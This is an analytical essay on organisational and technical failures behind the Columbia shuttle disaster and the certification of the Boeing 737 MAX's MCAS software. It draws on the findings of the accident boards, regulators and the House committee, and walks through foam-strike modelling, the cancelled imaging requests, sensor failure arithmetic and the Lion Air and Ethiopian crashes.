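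Delays had pushed Columbia's last mission, STS-107, behind STS-112 and STS-113. On STS-112, in October 2002, a foot-long chunk of the left bipod ramp came off and gouged insulation on one of the boosters. Photo analysts recommended that NASA record an In-Flight Anomaly, as it had done for every earlier bipod ramp loss it had noticed. A control board chaired by the program manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against it. Instead the board gave the tank project an "action", an assignment to find the cause and propose a remedy. The deadline was December 5, after the planned launch of STS-113, and was later postponed until after Columbia's flight.

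At the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31, Jerry Smelser, the tank project's manager, argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. But the design had changed, and experienced workers had also made the ramps that failed. As with the O-rings, managers were treating earlier escapes from disaster as evidence of safety.

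NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review that there was a 99 percent chance the foam would stay on. It had counted the left and right ramps together on 61 flights, although no photograph had ever shown foam missing from the right one. One loss among 122 ramps would mean that about 99 percent kept their foam, which may be how the office got its figure. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's, or about 10 percent. At that rate, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the next two flights would lose ramp foam.

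Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "no safety issue". NASA did not alter the tanks. The papers for Columbia's own readiness review do not discuss the STS-112 loss, because program rules required a discussion of anomalies but not of "actions".

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, had been at the October review. On January 21, while Columbia was in orbit, she reread the tank project's charts and wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". She was mainly concerned about the next mission, on which NASA's space-station schedule depended. Evidently she saw that the argument was bad but still accepted its conclusion about Columbia.

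### Who analyzed the shuttle as a whole?

United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran the shuttle day to day, delegated hazard analysis to Boeing. From 2001 the Shuttle Program no longer required Boeing to do integrated hazard analyses, which cover the whole vehicle, and Boeing studied only hazards within each subsystem.

The remaining method was to start with a component, consider how it might fail, and work up to the consequences. This suits a pump or a valve but can easily miss the danger from foam, because a tank that has lost part of a foam ramp still delivers its fuel, and a wing panel is sound until something hits it. The resulting list of critical items had 5,396 entries. For 4,222 of them, a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

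The Integration Office still existed, but the Orbiter Office did many of its tasks and had higher-ranking managers. NASA had a procedure for revising a hazard analysis after a design change but not after a problem in flight, and nobody updated Hazard Report 37 after STS-112. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that a stronger Integration Office would probably have insisted on an update, which would have required engineers to consider what foam could do to the heat shield.

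That seems likely, though an update might not have changed the conclusion. The Integration Office had considered foam damage in 1992 and accepted it. Without a test of large foam pieces against RCC, even a good integrated analysis could have led to the usual conclusion that foam was too light to matter.

### What the Crater model predicted

Boeing's engineers started estimating the damage on Saturday, January 18, although a senior manager at United Space Alliance had said the work could wait until after the holiday weekend. They used an equation called Crater, which engineers had adapted from a 1966 formula for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft. It gives the depth p to which debris will penetrate a tile:

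p = K × L^0.45 × d^0.55 × (V − V*)^(2/3), where K = 0.0195 × ρP^0.27 ÷ (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))

L is the length of the debris, d its diameter and ρP its density. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. ST and ρT are the tile's compressive strength and density. Engineers took the constant 0.0195 from tests.

| Quantity | Range for which engineers had checked Crater | Columbia's foam |
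|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was 400 times the volume of anything in the tests, but someone checking the inputs one at a time might not have been very worried, because its shape, density and speed were all within range and its diameter was only three times the limit. For the same speed and materials, the formula predicts that a block 20 inches long and 6 inches thick would go about six times as deep as the largest test block, and nobody had checked whether real tiles behave that way.

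Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had always overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative. The formula also did not account for the tile's lower layer, which is denser and stronger than the rest.

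Both arguments are reasonable for small debris. But the tests had used small pieces and single tiles, so they couldn't show that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a suitcase-sized block.

The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved responsibility for this work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and Columbia's flight was the first without the direct involvement of the Huntington Beach engineers. The analyst did not consult them, partly because of the contracts for the move. This comes close to fragmented understanding in the strict sense, because the engineers with the most experience were not in the office that had to assess the damage. It is hard to know how much consulting them would have helped, since the Houston team already knew that the foam was hundreds of times too large for the model.

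The engineers had a different formula for the RCC panels. Boeing's predecessor Rockwell had checked it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders less than an inch thick, because engineers then thought ice was the only realistic threat. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. The engineers also worked out 15 possible places and angles of impact. Twelve were on tiles and only one was on RCC, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that RCC would survive a foam strike at up to 21 degrees, the same angle as in the one RCC case. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the RCC.

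### Three requests for a picture

Better film might have shown where the foam hit. One tracking camera had not kept Columbia in view, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The engineers therefore wanted the military to photograph the orbiter in space. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* traces three requests for these photographs.

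| Date | Sender | Recipient | Route | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, chair of the photo analysis group | Wayne Hale, launch integration manager at Kennedy | In person | Called a Defense Department representative at Kennedy on January 22 |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Telephone | Called the Defense Department's human spaceflight support office |
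| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, manager of shuttle engineering at Johnson | E-mail | Wrote back the next day that the orbiter's managers were not asking for pictures |

Under NASA's procedures, the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers analyzing the strike, should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a mission manager in charge, but nobody gave it that status. Its request would normally have gone through the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team and then to a flight controller. Managers from those two groups had taken little part in the analysis, so the team had Rocha send the request through his own engineering department instead. As a result, the request looked to shuttle managers like something the engineers wanted but did not need.

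On the morning of January 22, Hale started the military's planning and asked Phil Engelauf, in mission operations, to make the request official. Austin then told Ham what the two of them had done. Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. She spoke to four managers, including Engelauf and Ralph Roe, who was in charge of orbiter engineering, and all said they had none. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 a.m., less than 90 minutes after Hale had started the planning, a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request, telling the military that NASA had found resources of its own.

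Ham later said that she hadn't known the team wanted pictures. At the time, she objected that turning the orbiter would interrupt experiments and, according to someone's notes, that nothing could be done even if a picture showed damage. Managers recalled that earlier images had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do by then, and the board found no sign that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be. Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request images, but the decision was not his.

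The engineers who had heard about the cancellation by their meeting that afternoon wrongly thought that managers had considered their request and turned it down. Ham had stopped inquiries by Hale and Austin, and no senior manager had heard the team's case. A manager at United Space Alliance had told Pam Madera, the other co-chair, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the investigators later asked team members what the term meant, most of them shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the images it needed to assess the damage. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof in 1986.

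Rocha wrote an e-mail that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and warned of "potentially grave hazards". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, of mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected program managers to refuse again. The flight director LeRoy Cain heard about his concern anyway, asked whether the program wanted outside help, and wrote that he now considered the matter "a dead issue". On January 29 William Readdy, the head of space flight at Headquarters, accepted a military offer of pictures on condition that the work did not interfere with anything else, but the military took none.

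### From a full briefing to a few sentences

At 7 a.m. on January 24, contractor engineers briefed Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, on the Debris Assessment Team's results. So many people came that some stood in the hallway. The engineers explained their methods and went through five possible kinds of damage, but had not finished analyzing a sixth. They stressed that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's database and that they did not know where it had hit. Within these limits, they said, their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

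One slide on Crater became notorious after the investigators published a critique of it by Edward Tufte, who had also criticized the Challenger charts. According to the slide's heading, test data indicated conservatism. At the time, the team estimated the volume of the foam that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the foam in the tests, but the slide gave these figures only at the bottom.

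An hour later, McCormack gave the Mission Management Team an oral summary without the charts. The published transcript of this discussion is about 420 words, roughly three minutes of talk. McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said that one case was unfinished. Ham asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage, and then whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing. McCormack agreed both times. Nobody asked how the engineers had reached their conclusion. The official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

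Late on January 23, flight director Steve Stich told Columbia's commander and pilot by e-mail that experts had "no concern for RCC or tile damage". He mentioned the foam strike only in case a reporter asked about it.

McCormack's summary left out much of the reasoning but kept the engineers' conclusion. By January 26 the team had finished its last case, a strike near the landing-gear door, and Rocha himself reported that it posed no safety-of-flight issue. The next day he and several other engineers at Johnson told a manager that they agreed with the analysis, but they still wanted pictures. A manager who heard only the conclusion would not have known how little the engineers trusted the inputs.

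Some of the most worried people were studying the wrong danger. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley center, feared that heat would flatten two tires. He arranged after-hours tests in a landing simulator, which indicated that landing with two flat tires would be serious but survivable. He circulated the encouraging results widely, but showed the worst case only to his managers and a few engineers at Johnson. None of this reached the Mission Management Team.

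### Tile experts, RCC experts and the foam test

During the flight, managers relied heavily on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at Johnson whom they regarded as the expert on the heat shield. He told them that any tile damage would only need repair after landing and that they didn't need pictures. On January 22 he wrote to Roe that a large enough piece of foam could cause a hole to burn through the orbiter if it hit one of perhaps 200 to 400 places among the 23,000 tiles on the lower surface, but he expected this strike to have left a shallow gouge across two or three tiles.

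Schomburg was an expert on the tiles, which are light, brittle blocks that a thumbnail can dent. The RCC panels on the wing's front edge are made of a different material and fail differently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that neither Schomburg nor the managers clearly distinguished the two, so nobody asked whether his expertise covered the panels. Austin named the RCC panels among the orbiter's most critical areas in an e-mail to Ham on January 22. Two days later McCormack dismissed the danger to them in one sentence, saying that he saw no issue if the foam had hit the RCC.

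An RCC specialist had already given an opinion, so NASA's mistake was not simply that it asked the wrong specialist. On January 17, before anyone had calculated the foam's size or speed, Mike Gordon, the manager responsible for the RCC panels, agreed with a colleague at United Space Alliance that the piece did not look big enough to be a serious threat. The colleague added that, according to an existing analysis, the shuttle could return safely even if something had penetrated the panels. The people who knew the RCC best apparently shared the general belief that foam could not break it.

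On July 7, 2003, the investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam from a gas gun at an RCC panel at about 530 miles per hour. It made a hole roughly 16 inches across. Foam can hit this hard because it is so light. Once it leaves the tank, the air slows it sharply, and the accelerating shuttle runs into it.

The test disproved the assumption that RCC would survive such a strike, although it did not reproduce Columbia's exact damage. NASA could have run a similar test at any time in the previous twenty years, but no such result existed during the flight. Even if the engineers had combined everything NASA and its contractors knew about foam and RCC, they might still have underestimated the damage. A clear picture of a hole would have helped partly because they would not have needed that knowledge to see the damage.

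### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Ham told the Mission Management Team on January 21 that there was not much anyone could do about the strike. No one had studied whether that was true. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had found the damage early.

NASA's study assumed that managers asked for images by the third day of the flight, found them inconclusive, and sent astronauts outside on the fifth day to look at the wing. Columbia had no robotic arm on this mission, and the crew could not see the relevant panels from inside, but NASA judged that a spacewalk would have been easy. The crew would then have cut back their activity to save supplies. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air would have run out first, but they could have lasted until the morning of February 15.

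One option was to repair the wing in orbit. Astronauts would have stuffed the hole with metal tools and scraps of titanium, and held them in place with a bag of water that would freeze. The crew would have bailed out before landing. NASA rated the plan high risk because it could not verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

Rescue by Atlantis was more promising. Atlantis was due to launch on March 1, and its engines were already installed. Working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests, which left five days to reach Columbia. Weather records show that conditions would have allowed a launch in that period. Four astronauts would have flown up, brought Columbia's crew of seven across in spacesuits and returned with them. Controllers would then have sent the empty Columbia into the Pacific or left it in a higher orbit.

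The study described this plan as challenging but feasible, and everything would have had to go right. Atlantis would also have launched with the same kind of foam ramp, which had come off on about one flight in ten. NASA would have had to accept that risk for four more astronauts.

The rescue depended on NASA finding out before the seventh day of the flight that the damage might be catastrophic. Page asked Hale for pictures on the second day. Hale called the military on the morning of the seventh, and NASA cancelled the request before nine o'clock.

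## How was the 737 MAX's flight-control software approved without being examined as a whole?

In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the 737 MAX than its engineers first planned, but did not redo the safety analysis. People at Boeing and the FAA had examined the sensor, the software, the tail and the pilots' likely reactions mostly one at a time. Boeing had deliberately connected the sensor to the tail, whereas nobody had intended Columbia's fuel tank to affect its wing.

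### Why new engines led to new software

The MAX's engines have larger fans than those of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted the new engines farther forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce some lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, which tips the nose up. Boeing noticed this effect during preliminary design, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

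A pilot who tightens a turn should have to pull harder on the control column. If the nose starts to rise by itself, the column feels lighter just as the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Test pilots check for this in a wind-up turn, a fast turn that they steadily tighten. Airline pilots hardly ever fly that way, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without some correction the MAX might have failed the handling rules. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) says the correction was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

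Boeing altered the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The pilot's column moves only the elevator, a hinged panel along the stabilizer's rear edge. An electric motor slowly tilts the whole stabilizer so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevator.

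In the version that airlines received, MCAS worked like this:

1. The flight control computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. MCAS activated if the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the angle was above a threshold that depended on speed.
3. It tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees.
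4. When the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The FAA (2020) explained in a preliminary summary of its review that each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position. Two full commands with no correction in between would therefore move it five degrees. The pilots could also disconnect the motor with two cutout switches, but then they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

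### From rare turns to ordinary speeds

The original version of MCAS activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-load, the force that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. Different instruments measured the two, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not trigger MCAS in level flight. This version could move the stabilizer only about 0.6 degrees.

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. Air flows more slowly over the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the limit on this movement rose to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the requirement for a high g-load, because an aircraft can approach a low-speed stall in straight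 flight at a normal g-load.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS as airlines received it |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acted | Fast, tightening turns | Also at low speed in straight flight |
| Signs of trouble it needed | High angle of attack and high g-load | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement per activation | About 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to get there at 0.27 degrees per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |

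Both changes had sound aerodynamic reasons, but together they made MCAS about four times as powerful and removed the check that would have stopped a false reading from triggering it.

Boeing left the safety assessment unchanged because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. This makes some sense if the stabilizer moves by the same amount at low speed as at high speed, since the air pushes harder on the tail at high speed. But the new low-speed movements were larger and could repeat, and an aircraft speeds up soon after takeoff.

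### Who heard about the change?

Revision C of Boeing's software requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The table shows what the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the NTSB found about who learned of the addition of low speeds.

| Document or group | What it included or received |
|---|---|
| Boeing's system safety assessment | Nothing after Revision C |
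| Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures across the aircraft | Nothing after Revision C; Boeing did not submit it to the FAA |
| Boeing's hazard classification | Pilots reassessed the new version in a simulator, and the class stayed the same |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment for the FAA | No description of the low-speed function |
| Draft manual for pilots | A description of MCAS, which Boeing removed in early 2016 |
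| FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | A summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design |
| FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group and Flight Standardization Board | Too little to judge how MCAS might fail or what pilots should learn about it |

Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, and a few may have heard briefings on it. But the MAX's documents were largely revisions of those for the older 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. Many of the assumptions behind the hazard assessment appeared only in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets". The reviewers concluded that MCAS was "not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents that Boeing gave the FAA.

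The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS's safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's own certification unit. That unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program. Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf were supposed to try to settle questions inside the company first. If they did talk to an FAA specialist, Boeing's procedures required a written summary of the conversation.

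The reviewers believed that FAA engineers who knew all the details would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. If so, this was fragmented understanding in the strict sense, because different FAA offices had received different pieces of the description. The missing manual pages are harder to classify, because Boeing had no formal process for getting all its specialists to agree to the removal, but prosecutors later brought a criminal case over what the company had told the FAA's training evaluators.

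The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also called the oversight of MCAS fragmented. According to its report, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without fully understanding it and did not know that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and judged Boeing and the FAA more harshly than the international reviewers did. The two groups largely agree on the fragmentation, even though the international team included FAA employees.

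A chief engineer cannot study every function of an airliner and has to rely on what others think is worth raising. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The reviewers thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have told the FAA that MCAS was new.

### The rule for changed products

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer updating an approved design must show that the changes, and the areas they affect, meet the applicable rules, but it doesn't have to prove the whole aircraft safe again. This saves much work on parts with a long record of safe use.

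The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked well for separate, self-contained changes. It worked badly for MCAS because it covered only the parts that a change altered or affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS depended on their readings. A false reading could set off misleading warnings on the older 737, and on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the tail.

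If someone wires an old smoke detector to a building's main switch so that smoke cuts off the electricity, burnt toast can black out the building, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. An inspector who checks only how the new wiring affects the detector will miss this. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which in this example include the detector.

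They also criticized the rule because it did not account for how changes add up. The FAA had raised this point itself when discussing how much training pilots would need to move from the NG to the MAX. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on January 26, 2016, about two months before Boeing extended MCAS.

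Another regulation requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use cockpit equipment, including in combination with other equipment. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the regulation, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it.

Fully analyzing the aircraft after every small change would be expensive and might discourage manufacturers from making improvements. The reviewers accepted part of this objection and proposed that the depth of the analysis depend on how much a change matters to the whole aircraft. This approach still requires someone to recognize early that a change matters, and few people at Boeing thought MCAS did.

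### The arithmetic behind a single sensor

Engineers classify a failure by its worst likely effect, and the class determines how often they may allow it to happen. These are the usual limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 |
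| Hazardous | Serious loss of control or safety margin | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, as long as the sensor would trigger it falsely no more than once in 100,000 hours.

Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in more extreme flight conditions, which should have made a single sensor much harder to justify. But its assessment took credit for how seldom the aircraft would be in those conditions:

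1/1,000 (chance of being in those conditions) × 1/10,000 (rate of system failure) = 1/10,000,000

With this credit, even a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the hazardous limit. The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights, and that the industry did not normally use it in this kind of safety calculation.

One failure in 100,000 hours may sound rare, but 350 aircraft flying eight hours a day log about a million hours a year. Such a fleet could have ten false activations a year and still comply. This is tolerable only if pilots almost always recover. If q is the chance that a crew fails to do so, then:

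crash rate = 1/100,000 × q

To keep the crash rate within the catastrophic limit of 1 in a billion, q can be no more than 1 in 10,000. MCAS activated falsely on three known flights before regulators grounded the MAX, and two of them crashed. If q had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would have been about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate q well, but they are enough to rule out a value as low as the required 1 in 10,000.

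Using a second sensor would have helped a great deal. If each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours, and the causes are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. It is more reasonable to assume that the sensors fail independently than it was for Challenger's O-rings, because the same cold stiffened the O-rings together. Boeing has since made MCAS compare the two sensors.

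### Four seconds

The "major" rating depended on pilots acting quickly. FAA guidance for flight tests allows one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. Manufacturers had come to treat this as a prediction of how fast airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

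A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. The reviewers found no study supporting the guidance for ordinary crews, and they traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many seconds or even minutes to respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the time assumed in the guidance, even when they expected the event. The House committee's staff reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed about ten seconds to respond and had called the outcome catastrophic.

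MCAS could move the stabilizer its full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Boeing had demonstrated acceptable handling with the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees out of position. It calculated that figure from three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the pilots' own switches, rather than at MCAS's faster rate. Because the switches moved the stabilizer more slowly, a pilot had to hold them for 12.5 seconds to undo a full MCAS movement.

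Boeing assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each of them. But if each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot undoes only 2, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, and the next activation makes it 5.

To check these assumptions, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate a sensor failure that could cause this movement. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turning and felt the nose drop, without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing had also carried over from earlier aircraft its assumptions about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, but on those aircraft the fault did not move the stabilizer. Nobody checked what would happen when a crew faced the false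 reading and the stabilizer movement together.

Boeing also missed this in its analysis of combined failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the case it thought was worst, in which one sensor stops working while the other gives a false reading. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single sensor failure is far more likely, and MCAS had made that much more dangerous.

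Boeing could have run a more realistic test fairly simply by feeding a false angle of attack into a simulator, letting every resulting alarm go off, and putting ordinary airline pilots at the controls. Its own instructions for safe design also called for engineers to try to remove a hazard, or add protections and warnings, before relying on the crew.

### The night before Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. For several days in October 2018, the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display kept disappearing. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar reset circuit breakers, ran self-tests and returned the aircraft to service, but the problem came back. On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The repair was reasonable, because later examination found a faulty connection inside the old sensor, according to the *Aircraft Accident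 Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

The replacement sensor had come off another airliner in 2017, and Xtra Aerospace had miscalibrated it while repairing it in Florida. The old sensor had triggered out-of-range error messages. The replacement gave believable readings that were about 21 degrees too high.

The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended test equipment, so he used an approved alternative, moving the sensor's vane by hand and reading the result from a computer. The FAA says the investigation confirmed that the existing procedures would have revealed the error. But the engineer did not write down the readings. He later gave investigators photographs of his work, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others showed a different aircraft. The investigators could not establish whether he had done the test properly.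 The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the final report came out.

A different crew from the one that later crashed flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

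After landing, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. The aircraft's log omitted the stick shaker and the runaway-stabilizer checklist. BAAA quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that these omissions made it harder for the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew to act correctly. The mechanics responded sensibly to the logged faults by flushing the lines used to measure air pressure and cleaning an electrical connector.

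An AOA DISAGREE message should have alerted the crew that the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing had intended the message to be standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. It did not appear on this flight. The Indonesian investigators thought its absence had made the fault harder for the mechanics to find.

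The pilots who took over the aircraft at dawn lacked three pieces of information that others had by 2:30 a.m., when the mechanics released it. The captain who had flown it the previous evening knew how to stop the nose from dropping, the engineer in Denpasar knew that the sensor was new, and Boeing knew what MCAS did with a false reading.

### Eleven minutes over the Java Sea

The captain's stick shaker had already started when Flight 610 took off at 6:20 a.m. Within about half a minute, the first officer had called out that the two speed readings disagreed and that the two altitude readings did too. The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, steps that pilots should know by heart, but the first officer did not respond. He took more than three minutes to find the written checklist.

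When the flaps were fully up, MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds. The captain then asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, though the pilots apparently did not realize this. The crew retracted the flaps about two minutes later, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of that decision.

MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, one of the pilots trimmed the nose back up, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the airspeed checklist and answering controllers, who kept giving him new headings.

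At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The investigators' account of the handover mentions no warning about how much trimming the aircraft needed. The table shows the next minute. One trim unit equals one degree, and a lower number means the stabilizer is pushing the nose farther down.

| Local time | Trim command | Duration | Trim units afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
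|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose down | 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose up | 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, nose down | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, nose up | 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, nose down | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, nose up | 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, nose down | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

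The captain had usually held the switch for three to seven seconds at a time. The first officer mostly pressed it more briefly and pulled back on the column, as pilots naturally do when the nose drops. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was losing more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended eight seconds later.

Both men had flown more than 5,000 hours. The first officer's training records noted difficulty with manual flying and a tendency to fixate on one thing. The Indonesian investigators concluded that weaknesses like these had reappeared on the flight, along with poor communication between the pilots. They also blamed the many alerts and repeated activations, which made the situation difficult.

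### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If a false angle-of-attack reading made the nose drop repeatedly, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew followed part of this procedure four months later.

Shortly after takeoff on March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, some 59 degrees above the right one. No airliner climbs normally at an angle close to that, but MCAS had no check to reject the reading. The captain's stick shaker went off, and his speed and altitude readings became wrong. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed this movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He fully reversed the second movement but not what remained of the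 first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

Neither MCAS nor the pilots' electric switches could move the stabilizer any longer, and it was still pushing the nose down. The engines had remained near takeoff power, so the aircraft was flying very fast. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. The MAX's training syllabus did not specifically cover this, and the Boeing engineering simulator that the international reviewers tried did not reproduce the forces on the wheel.

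The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the electric switches, so the crew had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

Ethiopia's final report on the March 2019 crash, published in December 2022, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to a false angle of attack, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Unusually, the NTSB (2022) published its comments on its own website because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the report.

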